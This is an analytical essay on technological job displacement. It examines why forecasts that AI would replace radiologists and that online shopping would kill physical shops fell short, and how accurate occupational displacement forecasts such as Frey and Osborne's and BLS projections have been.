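Radiologists had already used an earlier generation of image-reading software. In the 1990s developers built programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen for cancer. In trials, radiologists using the programs were more accurate than those working without them. The FDA approved the technology in 1998, and in 2001 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, began paying radiologists $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74 percent of the country's mammograms.

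The software performed poorly in ordinary clinics. Researchers analysed 430,000 screening mammograms from 200,000 women, taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 clinics in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors performed 20 percent more biopsies, in which they remove tissue for testing, but found no more cancer than before. The clinics chose whether to adopt the software, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways, but several other large clinical studies had similar findings.

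A separate review covered ten trials of the software and seventeen studies of double reading, in which a second clinician checks every film. The software did not raise the cancer detection rate, and clinics using it called back 10 percent more patients for further tests. A second human reader caught more cancers and slightly reduced callbacks.

One problem was that doctors relied too much on the software. In a 2004 trial, 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms with the software's prompts, and other readers read the same films without them. Those with the prompts found barely half of the cancers, while those without found 68 percent. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had missed, probably because doctors took the lack of a prompt as a sign that the film was clear. This is a reason to doubt that a human check will catch a machine's errors.

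Medicare stopped paying extra for the tool in 2018, after encouraging its use for seventeen years even though it did little for patients. Payment rules can therefore speed up the adoption of weak technology as well as hold back good technology. Radiologists had adopted the software without losing any work.

Newer software performs better. In a Swedish trial of more than 80,000 women, published in 2023, one radiologist working with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, according to Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input*. A screening programme that normally uses two readers could therefore use one for many mammograms.

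### Reading is only part of the job

A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and sometimes patients, teaching, and reviewing requests for imaging.

If software did all the reading and nothing else changed, a hospital could handle the same number of scans with 64 percent of its radiologists. That would be a severe loss of jobs but not the end of the profession, and a 56 percent rise in scans would offset the loss.

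The 36 percent figure is old and covers only hospital staff. One reader of Mousa's essay objected that many radiologists now work entirely from home, reading images with almost no contact with patients and little with other doctors. Their work is much closer to that of Hinton's former student, and AI could replace a larger share of it. Gans and his co-authors had listed the tasks that would remain for people, including choosing which images to take, guiding procedures and overriding the machine, but they left open whether radiologists or other specialists would do them.

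### Approval, payment and liability

The FDA sets a higher standard for software that works alone than for software that assists a doctor, because a hidden defect in autonomous software could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. For an assistive tool, a licensed physician still reads the scan and signs the report, and the maker only has to show that the tool performs as well as one already on the market. Makers of autonomous tools must also show that the software will reject any scan it can't handle, such as a blurry image or one from an unusual scanner.

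IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, is one of the few tools to have met the autonomous standard. It may be used only on adults not already diagnosed with the disease, and it needs two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If the photographs are too poor, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist.

Hospitals also need someone to pay for the reading and someone to accept liability for mistakes. Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. Many malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, and one, Berkley, sells a policy with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers worry that one faulty program could injure many patients. To get round these exclusions, the maker of IDx-DR promises to compensate clinics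 for the software's errors if they used it as the label prescribes.

These rules could in principle explain why radiologists still read the scans, but the rules exist partly because the technology was weak. In October 2025 the AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let makers of some radiology software skip the usual review before sale. The FDA refused in April 2026. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency said that over several years it had put every application for one type of detection software on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or results.

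Radiologists did lobby over the request, but there is little evidence that this protected their jobs. The American College of Radiology passed on its members' concerns and urged changes if the plan went ahead. In its comments to the FDA, it also proposed that practices using AI be required to earn accreditation. Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the exemption, and some came from outside the profession. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, told the FDA that the existing process "successfully filters out under-performing algorithms", as Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* reports. More importantly, the request covered only software that assists radiologists, so granting it would not have let a hospital do without them.

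### Faster reading and more scans

Hinton's explanation that demand for health care is elastic has some support from the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year of the change, but the hospital laid off no radiologists.

Digital images also cut the time doctors waited for results. The median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients discharged from emergency departments, and from 84 hours to 35 for admitted patients. Doctors ordered more scans, including some that had previously been too slow to be useful. Whole-body CT, for example, once reserved for exceptional trauma cases, became common. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose 60 percent, mostly because doctors ordered more imaging at each visit.

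The figures don't show how much of that growth digital images caused. The productivity study covers one Canadian hospital, while the 60 percent figure covers the whole United States, and scanners were also getting faster over the same years.

The argument that faster reading brings in more scans is weaker for AI. For that to happen, results have to arrive sooner or cost less, but outpatient waits more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, though AI may have kept them from growing longer. Demand seems to have risen mostly for other reasons, such as an ageing population and wider insurance coverage, which Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions. Hinton's account may fit the next decade better than the last one.

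### How much was adaptation?

The 2016 forecast failed mostly because the technology was weak. Adaptation by radiologists probably explains little of the failure. Until recently the software could not do the whole reading task, let alone the whole job, so radiologists would have kept their work even if they had ignored AI. Rising demand then turned a stable profession into one with a shortage.

Rules mattered less at first because there was little good autonomous software for them to block, though they may have discouraged companies from developing it. Assistive software faced much lower barriers and also spread slowly, which suggests that rules were not the main obstacle.

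Radiologists have adapted, but mainly in ways that will matter later. They decide which tools to buy, test them on their own patients and sell the finished report. Rad AI, whose software helps radiologists write reports, expects to reach 20 percent of the US market, or more than 80 million exams a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026). The company's figures imply a market of about 400 million exams a year. Like Rad AI, most companies in this field sell to existing practices and hospitals. A new practice that used AI in place of doctors would still need a physician's final read for Medicare to pay it.

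Banks kept tellers employed by opening branches and giving them a new sales role. Unlike tellers, radiologists did not need a new role because AI had not taken over their existing work.

### Late 2026

AI tools for reading images are starting to answer more than one question each, as developers build on foundation models, large general models that they can adapt to many tasks. In September 2026 the FDA cleared one of the first such products for chest X-rays. It helps doctors detect and locate several kinds of abnormality, including lung nodules and collapsed lungs (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*).

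Other models draft the report itself. Aidoc's First Read writes a preliminary report on a chest X-ray, covering more than 100 possible findings, according to Reuter's *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (2026). Cognita's model made interpreting chest X-rays 18 percent more efficient in preliminary data (Hall, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). Harrison.ai announced in late November that the FDA had given its drafting software breakthrough status (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). All three products now have this status, which is meant to speed up development and review but doesn't allow a company to sell the product. Even so, radiology practices were already using such tools in approved research studies by June, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily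 News Clip* (2026).

Europe has gone further. In September the Berlin company Vara received an EU certificate for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. It was the first such certificate for breast screening, according to *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026). The EU had already cleared a tool from Oxipit to read chest X-rays autonomously.

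Vara's certificate covers only organised screening, so women with symptoms still see a radiologist. Radiologists also read any mammogram the software doesn't classify as clearly normal. But the software could still greatly reduce their workload. European programmes have every mammogram read twice, and Vara says about 97 percent are normal. If the software cleared half of all mammograms, it would remove at least half the reading. Constantin notes that the company's best-known study tested a different way of using the software, so the evidence for this use is less direct.

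Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospital system, argues that the law is now the main obstacle. He told a panel on March 25, 2026, that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals took on the regulatory challenge. Under his plan, AI would read the images first and radiologists would check only those it flagged as abnormal. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that two other hospital chiefs backed him. One of them, David Lubarsky, said that his hospital system's AI is wrong in about 3 of every 10,000 negative results for women who aren't at high risk.

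A low error rate can sound better than it is, because few women in a screening programme have cancer. If 50 in every 10,000 do, software that called every mammogram normal would be wrong about only those 50. Software whose only errors were 3 missed cancers would still have missed 6 percent of them. Radiologists also miss cancers, and may miss more than 6 percent, so the useful comparison is between the software and radiologists on the same patients.

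Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, said AI-only reading would "immediately result in patient harm and death". That claim is too sweeping, since Europe now allows AI-only reading for some mammograms. The New York hospital doctors' union, Doctors Council (2026), asked managers to "value healers over algorithms". They all have a stake in the outcome, as does Katz, who wants to cut costs.

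Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, questioned how much replacing radiologists would save. They account for less than 1 percent of the system's $9.2 billion budget, he said in AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, so replacing all of them would save less than $92 million a year. The system expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. Brunner also doubted that lawyers, legislators and lobbyists would let the rules change easily.

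The strongest objection to replacing radiologists is about liability. In *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, Rishi Seth, a radiologist who works for Rad AI, argues that if a hospital removes the radiologist, it is unclear whether the hospital, the treating doctor or the vendor is responsible for a missed cancer. He adds that vendors disclaim responsibility for diagnosis. But Seth also thinks autonomous reading is highly likely to become viable eventually, which he had little commercial reason to say because Rad AI sells to radiologists.

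### Early or wrong?

Emanuel's forecast will almost certainly fail, since the profession is still growing a year before his deadline. Hinton's is harder to judge. Even his ten-year limit has passed, and American radiologists still read the scans, but the task he had in mind is closer to automation than ever.

The best early sign that he was right about the task would be a rising share of scans that no doctor reads. This can be checked in Europe, where Vara and Oxipit already have permission. If European hospitals use such tools widely and safely while American hospitals still can't, rules will have become the main barrier in the United States. If European hospitals still don't use them, the barrier is probably the software or a lack of demand for it.

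Even if doctors had fewer scans to read, the number of radiologists would fall only if the work left for each scan shrank faster than the number of scans grew. Job postings, pay and residency places would probably fall first, because hospitals can stop hiring long before they cut staff. Training is also slow. A physician who was in college when Hinton spoke was in the second year of residency in 2024, when they wrote about the forecast for The New Republic. Doctors who start training now could face a very different market by the time they qualify.

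Hinton's correction to his forecast implies a date of 2031. If software is reading most routine scans alone by then and residency programmes are shrinking for lack of jobs, he was about ten years early. If software is reading most scans but hospitals are still competing to hire radiologists, he was right about the task but wrong to tell people to stop training. If doctors still read nearly everything for another decade, even where the law lets software work alone, he was wrong about the task as well.

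## Did online shopping displace physical shops?

Weak technology is a smaller part of the explanation for shops than for radiologists, because a website could sell books well in the 1990s, while software could not do a radiologist's job in 2016. Most shopkeepers also lacked the legal protection that doctors have.

### The forecasts

In February 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll, writing in Newsweek, dismissed internet enthusiasts' promise that "stores will become obsolete". He argued that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. Online sales were still only 0.6 percent of American retail sales at the end of 1999, near the top of the dot-com boom, and 1.0 percent a year later, according to FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales*.

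The idea came back after the financial crisis. *The Ongoing Evolution of US Retail* (Hortaçsu and Syverson, 2015) traces the phrase "death of retail" to 2009. In January 2013 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told the technology site PandoDaily that "retail guys are going to go out of business". He argued that chains have to pay for property as well as stock, so few could survive losing 20 to 30 percent of their revenue to online sellers.

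By the late 2010s newspapers were writing about a "retail apocalypse". In April 2019 analysts at the bank UBS made a more specific forecast than Andreessen's. They estimated that 75,000 more American shops would have to close by 2026 if online sales rose from 16 to 25 percent of retail sales.

### How much of retail moved online

Online sales made up nearly 18 percent of US retail sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026). They came to $347.3 billion, up 10.4 percent from a year earlier, while total retail sales rose 5.6 percent. These figures imply that offline sales, in person or otherwise, grew by about 4.6 percent. Some of that growth is inflation, but offline sales are not collapsing.

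The Census Bureau, which compiles the figures, classifies a sale as online based on how the customer orders, regardless of the seller. An order that a shopper places on Walmart's app and collects from a Walmart car park counts as an online sale. The 18 percent figure therefore overstates what established shops have lost to online-only sellers.

The rise in online shopping's share of retail sales that UBS's forecast depended on has probably happened. UBS's starting figure of 16 percent must rest on a narrower definition of retail, because the Census share for 2018 was 9.9 percent. The Census share has since risen by about four fifths, and a similar proportional rise from 16 percent would give nearly 29 percent. The forecast of 75,000 closures is harder to check, because chains open and close shops every year and a list of closures leaves out the openings. *Inside the decline of sales occupations*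 (Rieley, 2020) reports that the number of retail establishments rose by 0.13 percent between 2016 and 2018, at the height of the "retail apocalypse" coverage.

Hortaçsu and Syverson made their own forecast in 2015, product by product. They assumed that the online share of each product's sales, Y, would follow an S-shaped curve over time:

Y = L / (1 + A·e^(−Bt))

Here t is time, A and B set the timing and steepness of the rise, and L is the ceiling. The data up to 2013 were too thin to estimate L reliably. Hortaçsu and Syverson's estimates were usually less than five percentage points above the online share already reached, which they thought unrealistic, so they set L to 100 percent. This assumes that every product eventually moves online completely. On that assumption, nine of eleven product categories would be at least half online by 2025. The two exceptions were food and drink, and drugs,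 health and beauty.

About 28 percent of clothing sales should have been online in 2018 according to the curve for clothing, but Rieley gives 34 percent. Printed books moved online more slowly than predicted, with 43 percent sold online in 2016 against roughly 54 percent on their curve. The sources' definitions differ slightly, but a gap of 11 points is large, and bookselling was widely thought to be a settled case. The curves' ceiling of 100 percent makes no allowance for buyers who like shops or for shops that give them a reason to come.

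The forecast for retail as a whole, by contrast, was too low. Hortaçsu and Syverson calculated that the online share of retail would stay below 20 percent even if all nine categories moved entirely online, a case they called "rather extreme". The share is now close to 18 percent, although Americans still buy plenty of clothes and furniture in shops. Much of the growth must have come from products that the calculation left out, such as groceries.

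### Online sellers or warehouse clubs?

Department stores were in trouble before online shopping was big enough to hurt them. Their sales peaked in 1999, when less than 1 percent of retail was online, and by 2013 had fallen 37 percent without adjusting for inflation. Hortaçsu and Syverson argue that warehouse clubs and supercenters, such as Costco and the larger Walmarts, caused much of the decline. These stores sell a full range of groceries alongside clothes, furniture and appliances at low prices.

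Sales at warehouse clubs and supercenters rose from $40 billion in 1992 to $420 billion in 2013, while sales by online and mail-order houses rose from $35 billion to $348 billion. Amazon added about $38 billion of American sales between 2000 and 2013, and Costco added $50 billion. Warehouse clubs and supercenters added 660,000 jobs between 2000 and the start of 2015, as traditional department stores cut 350,000.

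To see whether the two changes were connected, Hortaçsu and Syverson compared 3,136 counties between 2003 and 2013, controlling for growth in each county's total number of businesses and shops. Each extra warehouse club or supercenter was associated with a loss of 0.69 department stores. The average county gained 0.67 warehouse clubs and supercenters, which predicts a loss of 0.46 department stores, and the actual loss was 0.40. Bookshops, furniture shops, toy shops and office suppliers also did worse in counties that gained more warehouse clubs and supercenters, but there was no clear link for clothing, electronics, sporting goods or food shops.

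The match is weaker evidence than it looks. A discount department store that adds a full grocery range is officially reclassified as a supercenter. If the county figures for department stores include discount stores, such a conversion would remove one department store and add one supercenter without any shop closing. Warehouse clubs may also choose to open where department stores are already weak. Comparing counties also misses most of the effect of online shopping, because online sellers reach every county at once.

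The evidence on timing is stronger, and lower prices are a plausible reason. Leung and Li (2024) found that shoppers pay less after a supercenter or warehouse club opens. Department stores were once the low-priced newcomers, and ITIF's *The Process of Creative Destruction, Illustrated* (2022) traces the succession from department stores to chain stores to big-box stores. So part of the decline that reporters blamed on online shopping came from competition between two kinds of physical shop.

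But Hortaçsu and Syverson's data end around 2014, when 6.4 percent of retail sales were online, and they noted that e-commerce was already growing faster than warehouse clubs. Clothing shops showed no clear link with the clubs, so online shopping more likely explains their decline. Rieley found that the number of clothing shops fell 3.3 percent between 2013 and 2018, a small drop given that a third of clothing sales were online by 2018.

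### How the surviving chains took up online selling

Andreessen treated a chain's shops as a cost that online sellers avoid, but online sellers have to store their goods somewhere and pay someone to drive each parcel to a customer's door. Chains such as Walmart, Target and Best Buy already had stock within a few miles of most American homes, and they learned to use it to fill online orders.

Chains adapted mainly by using their shops as local warehouses. A customer orders on the chain's app, an employee picks the goods from the shelves, and the customer collects them. The chain pays for the picking, but the customer does the driving, which is the most expensive part of a delivery. Target goes furthest, with its stores handling more than 95 percent of its sales, including most online orders. Retailers call this mix of online and physical selling "omnichannel" retailing. BLS's *Industry and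 occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) credits it for the resilience of warehouse clubs and supercenters in the pandemic, when the online share of all retail rose from 10.6 to 14.5 percent in a year.

Shoppers were looking at televisions in Best Buy's stores and then ordering the same models from Amazon on their phones. Best Buy began matching online rivals' prices during the 2012 Christmas season and made the policy permanent in 2013. This reduced its margin on some sales but won sales from people who had come only to look. Target adopted year-round price matching at about the same time.

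Chains also copied the online firms' business model. Walmart opened its website to other sellers in 2009, which let it offer far more products without buying the stock, and Best Buy relaunched its marketplace in 2025. Retailers with busy websites can also charge suppliers for prominent placement. Walmart's advertising revenue reached $4.4 billion in the year to January 2025. That is a tiny fraction of its sales, but a larger share of it becomes profit because advertising costs far less to provide than groceries.

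Store chains gained some of their online capability by buying online firms. Walmart bought Jet.com for about $3.3 billion in 2016, kept its managers and technical staff for years, and closed the Jet site in 2020. Target bought Shipt, a same-day delivery service, for $550 million in 2017.

Adapting to online shopping was slow and expensive for physical retailers. Walmart's online sales passed $100 billion a year in its 2024 financial year, but its online business didn't make a quarterly profit until the spring of 2025, after more than two decades of selling online. A smaller company might have run out of money before then. In the year to early 2025, Walmart made a profit of $19.4 billion, Target $4.1 billion and Best Buy $0.9 billion. Best Buy has survived and takes roughly a third of its American revenue online, but its total sales have fallen by about a fifth since their pandemic peak, so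 it has adapted less successfully than Walmart.

### The sales-tax campaign

Established retailers also turned to politics. In *Quill v. North Dakota* (1992), the Supreme Court confirmed that a state could not make a seller collect its sales tax unless the seller had a physical presence there. Customers legally owed the tax themselves, but few paid it. In a state with an 8 percent tax, a television listed at $500 cost $540 in a shop and $500 from a seller with no presence in the state, so a shop could lose the sale even if it matched the list price.

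The big chains and their trade associations lobbied to close the gap, with support from states that wanted the revenue. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2017 that states and cities were missing $8 billion to $13 billion a year. A federal bill passed the Senate in 2013 but died in the House. In 2016 South Dakota passed a law intended to bring the question back to the Supreme Court. It applied to any seller with more than $100,000 of sales or 200 transactions in the state. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), a case against an online furniture seller, the Court overturned *Quill* by five votes to four.

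The chains won, but by then Amazon had been collecting tax on its own sales in every state that charged one since at least April 2017. It had been building warehouses near its customers to speed up delivery, which gave it a physical presence in more and more states. The ruling mattered more for smaller online sellers and for the independent merchants on Amazon's site, whose sales most states brought under the tax over the following years.

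The ruling did not stop the move online. The Census Bureau's measure of the online share of retail sales rose from 9.9 percent in 2018 to 16.1 percent in 2024, about a point a year, compared with 0.85 points a year just before the ruling. The pandemic accounts for some of that rise, so the tax may have slowed the shift a little. Political defence in this case removed an advantage that online sellers had but did not keep them out of the market.

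Car dealers have stronger legal protection. Hortaçsu and Syverson note that state franchise laws make it extremely difficult to sell new cars through an online-only business. Vehicles and parts made up about 22 percent of retail sales, and only 2.9 percent of vehicle and parts sales were online in 2013. Buyers may also want to test-drive a car first, but these older laws have probably kept more trade in physical premises than the sales-tax campaign has.

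### Whose shops were no help

Shops are complementary assets only if customers have a reason to visit them. People go to a supercenter every week for food, so collecting an online order there takes only a few extra minutes. Department stores in malls sold things that most families buy a few times a year, stocked much the same goods as their rivals, and had to pay for large buildings even when few people came. Hortaçsu and Syverson found that some expensive department stores survived by serving richer shoppers who wanted attentive service, while mid-market ones struggled.

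Sears, a mid-market retailer, had sold by post for a century and knew how to take remote orders and ship goods across the country, but it closed its general catalogue in 1993, two years before Amazon opened. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2018 after years of falling sales. Warehouse clubs had been taking its customers for longer than Amazon had.

Bookshops had the opposite problem to department stores, because a book is the same wherever one buys it. A website could offer more titles than any physical shop, and customers gave up little by ordering online. Borders, the second-largest American bookshop chain, closed in 2011. Between 2013 and 2018 the number of bookshops and newsdealers fell by 15.2 percent and their employment by 15.9 percent. The decline was serious, but most of the shops open in 2013 were still open in 2018.

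Video rental came closest to full displacement. Once customers could stream films, they no longer needed discs or a local shop to rent them from. Blockbuster, the largest chain, went bankrupt in 2010. Statisticians don't count rental as retail, but purchases of films and music also moved online, where 79.5 percent of sales took place by 2013.

When a retail chain fails, other chains can take over its shops. The Dispatch reports that Burlington, a discount clothing chain, plans to grow from 1,103 shops to 2,000, often by taking over sites from bankrupt chains such as Bed Bath & Beyond. Counting only the bankruptcies would record those sites as lost.

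### The jobs that official projections expected

Government economists made the opposite mistake from Andreessen. BLS projected that retail employment would grow 5 percent between 2014 and 2024, in line with the rest of the economy, according to the Center for Popular Democracy's *Retail Jobs Today*. Its next projections, for 2016 to 2026, also showed substantial growth in retail occupations, according to IWPR's *Retail Occupations*. By 2020, BLS expected a slight fall.

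| What BLS projected | Starting point | Projection | Figure for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail sector jobs, 2014–24 | about 15.6 million | +5% | 15.5 million |
| Retail salespersons, 2018–28 | 4.51 million | 4.41 million | 3.94 million |
| Cashiers, 2018–28 | 3.65 million | 3.51 million | 3.16 million |

Four years before the end of the projection decade, salespersons had already lost more than five times as many jobs as BLS expected for the whole decade, and cashiers more than three times as many. Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, calls the projection of stable retail sales jobs a major miss. He dates the decline to the years after 2014, though Census data show an earlier downturn. BLS's surveys may have detected it late because they cover small businesses less well.

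Deming, Ong and Summers (2025), in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, found 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013. They call this a 25 percent decline, but that figure is the fall in the occupation's share of all jobs, from 7.5 to 5.7 percent. Total employment grew 14.5 percent over the decade, so the share would have fallen to about 6.6 percent even if the number of sales workers had stayed the same. Growth in other jobs therefore accounts for roughly half of the 25 percent decline. The loss of sales jobs was still large, and it began before the pandemic.

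Online shopping also created jobs. The number of stockers and order fillers, who shelve goods and pack orders, rose from 1.8 million to more than 2.8 million over the same decade, and the number of light delivery drivers rose by 29 percent. Deming and colleagues attribute much of the growth in stockers to online retailers' warehouses. Their figures do not measure how many former salespeople took these jobs, and a sales assistant in a small town could not easily move to a warehouse two hours away.

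Workers who stayed in retail did not do especially well either. Output per worker rose quickly, but average real pay in the sector fell by about 0.5 percent a year between 2003 and 2014, according to Hortaçsu and Syverson. Customers got some of the savings, since retailers' margins on consumer spending fell from 11.9 to 10.6 percent between 1997 and 2013. Owners' share of the sector's income also rose.

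BLS now expects retail employment to fall slightly. Its January 2026 article projected a loss of 181,900 jobs, or 1.2 percent, between 2024 and 2034, but three quarters of that loss was at petrol stations, because of electric cars. General merchandise stores, which include supercenters, would gain 75,500 jobs. In August, BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) cut the expected loss for the whole sector to 27,500 jobs between 2025 and 2035.

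Job prospects look worse for the occupations than for the sector as a whole. BLS expects cashiers to lose about 314,000 jobs by 2034, more than any other occupation, mainly because of self-checkout, so online shopping isn't needed to explain the decline. BLS expects salespersons to lose only about 20,000 jobs, or 0.5 percent. Three earlier sets of projections were too high, and this one may be too, especially as BLS expects the online share to keep rising.

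### Sector, firm and occupation

For retail as a whole, the forecasts of collapse were wrong, and adaptation by established chains was probably not the main reason. In 2013 about 45 percent of American retail sales were of food, vehicles, or drugs and beauty products, and less than 5 percent of sales in each category were online. The chains would have kept most of these sales for years even if they had ignored the internet, because the goods are bulky or perishable, customers want them the same day, or the law protects the seller.

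Adaptation mattered much more for the survival of individual firms than for the sector as a whole, though it has begun to matter for the sector too, as groceries move online through the supercenters' own apps. Andreessen was right that some big chains would go out of business, but Sears had lost well over half its revenue by the time it went bankrupt, far more than the 20 to 30 percent he thought would be enough. He was wrong about Walmart, whose property turned out to be the cheapest way to deliver many online orders. Warehouse clubs account for some of the failures that people blame on Amazon, but their share is uncertain because the best study covers only the years before online sales tripled.

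The pessimists' forecasts for sales workers were closer to the truth than those of BLS. The number of salespersons fell by nearly 13 percent between 2018 and 2024, while total retail employment hardly changed. The chains' success did not protect the occupation. An order on Target's app requires a worker to pick the goods from the shelf, but not a salesperson.

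## How often have displacement forecasts been wrong, and where were they right?

The forecasts about bank tellers, radiologists and shops are famous partly because they seemed to fail. A confident forecast that an occupation will disappear makes a good story if employers are still hiring ten years later. Few people retell the forecast that computers would replace typists, because it came true and now sounds obvious.

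Well-known forecasts are a bad guide to how often forecasters are wrong. Suppose half of 100 displacement forecasts come true. If writers later retell 20 of the 50 failures but only 2 of the 50 successes, readers will see 22 forecasts, of which 91 percent failed.

Lists of forecasts can also hide displacement, because they omit occupations that shrank without anyone having made a memorable forecast about them. Official statistics can miss shrinking occupations too. After the government changed its list of occupations around 2000, BLS could check only about half of its 1996 occupational projections (Wyatt 2010, *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections*). Statisticians may be more likely to merge or redefine shrinking occupations than stable ones. If so, the occupations that can still be compared would understate how much occupations shrank overall.

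A fairer test grades every forecast in a set that was fixed before the outcomes were clear. Few displacement forecasts come in such sets. The nearest substitutes are Frey and Osborne's scores for 702 occupations, Handel's review of the occupations that writers on automation named as vulnerable, and BLS's projections for the whole economy.

### How Frey and Osborne got to 47 percent

Frey and Osborne's 47 percent figure, a share of all American jobs, came out of a workshop at Oxford in early 2013. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) traces how they got from the workshop to that figure.

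Frey and Osborne and a group of machine learning experts judged, for each of 70 occupations, whether the best computer-controlled equipment could do every task, assuming enough data existed. They marked 37 as fully automatable and 33 as not.

They then listed features of jobs that they expected to hold machines back, and called these bottlenecks. From O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations, they took nine measures of dexterity, creativity and social skill, including originality and persuasion. A statistical model estimated how the nine measures related to the 70 labels. Its general form is

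p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

Here x is an occupation's nine scores, f is a curve fitted to the 70 examples, and p is the probability that machines could take over the occupation. Frey and Osborne used the model to calculate p for all 702 occupations and classed those with a p of 0.7 or more as high risk. These occupations employed 47 percent of American workers in 2010.

The share of workers classed as at high risk depends heavily on the cut-off. When Coelli and Borland recalculated it, the share was 64 percent with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31 percent with a cut-off of 0.9.

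The forecast also depends on the labels for the 70 occupations, some of which look wrong. The group marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their work includes interviewing staff and advising managers. The group also assumed that enough data existed, which left out part of many jobs, since skilled workers often have to collect the data themselves.

Frey and Osborne expected manual dexterity to be an obstacle to automation, yet their model gave higher probabilities of automation, on average, to occupations that need more of it. Coelli and Borland suspect that the original labels caused this, because the problem persisted when they tried simpler models.

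Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn reached a competing estimate of 9 percent by allowing for differences between workers with the same job title. But Coelli and Borland attribute most of the gap between 9 and 47 percent to the survey data behind the lower figure, which sort all workers into only 39 broad groups.

### Did the high-risk jobs go?

Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they gave only a loose period, so no one can fairly judge their forecast on scale or timing. But if their probabilities were informative, employment should have grown more slowly in the occupations they ranked as riskier.

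Coelli and Borland compared the automation forecasts with employment growth in 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018, giving larger occupations more weight. High-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 percent and the others by 10.9 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. The full range of probabilities predicted growth slightly better than the high-risk category did. Occupations with a probability of 1 grew about 6.6 percentage points less than those with a probability of 0, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. But the probabilities accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth.

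An older method predicted job growth better. Since 2003 economists have commonly sorted jobs into four groups by whether they are routine and whether they are manual or mental. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1 percent over the five years, while the other three groups grew by 11 to 12 percent. Once Coelli and Borland took these groups into account, Frey and Osborne's probabilities added almost nothing to the prediction. The two methods overlap heavily, since Frey and Osborne had put 81 percent of routine office and sales employment at high risk, but only 12 percent of managerial, professional and technical employment.

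Frey and Osborne were right about the direction for clerical work, which economists already expected to do badly. They did worse where their method departed from the older method. For example, they rated personal care aides as high risk, but the number of aides rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018.

Five years is a short test for a claim about one or two decades, and these were years of economic growth. Coelli and Borland got similar results when they started from 2010, but that adds only three years. The test is good evidence that the ranking was weak in the 2010s, but not about what machines will be able to do by the early 2030s.

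### The occupations that writers named

For a 2022 BLS review, Handel collected 27 occupations that widely cited books and papers on robots and AI had used as examples of vulnerable work, then looked up what had happened to them.

Ten of the occupations Handel studied had probably felt little effect from earlier computers, so any decline would point to newer technology. Combined employment in these ten, which included translators, lorry drivers, cleaners and fast-food workers, grew by 13.9 percent between 2008 and 2018, about twice as fast as employment overall. The number of translators rose by 49 percent even as machine translation improved rapidly. Only the number of surgeons fell sharply, by 30 percent, and Handel doubts that robots were the reason.

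The other 17 had already been through earlier waves of computing, and they did worse. As a group they grew by only 2.7 percent. Nine of the 16 with comparable figures shrank.

Of the 26 occupations with figures for the decade, four (15 percent) lost at least a quarter of their jobs. They were surgeons, computer programmers, journalists and telemarketers. Handel also looked at 669 occupations that he could follow from 1999 to 2018, and found that about 15 percent shrank by a quarter or more per decade. The writers' examples were thus no more likely to shrink that much than an occupation picked at random.

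Several of the falls in employment also had causes other than AI. BLS attributes most of the fall in telemarketing jobs to caller ID and "do not call" registries, which let people opt out of sales calls, and much of the decline in programming jobs to offshoring. A forecast that AI would empty the call centres would have been right that telemarketing jobs would decline but wrong about the main cause.

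Handel's review is a weaker test of forecasts than it first appears. The books and papers mostly came out during the 2010s, so part of the decade he measured was already over when their authors wrote. His figures show that mass displacement had not begun by 2018, although some of these authors implied it had. For later years, he compares their claims with BLS projections to 2029, which are also forecasts.

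### How BLS grades itself

BLS publishes ten-year projections for hundreds of occupations, including many that attract little interest, and later checks them, which largely avoids the selection problem. Most of the projections are for growth, so they test how well BLS foresees employment changes in general, not displacement alone.

BLS compares its projections with a naïve model, which assumes that each occupation will keep the same share of all jobs for ten years. To measure error, BLS adds up the absolute differences between each occupation's projected and actual shares.

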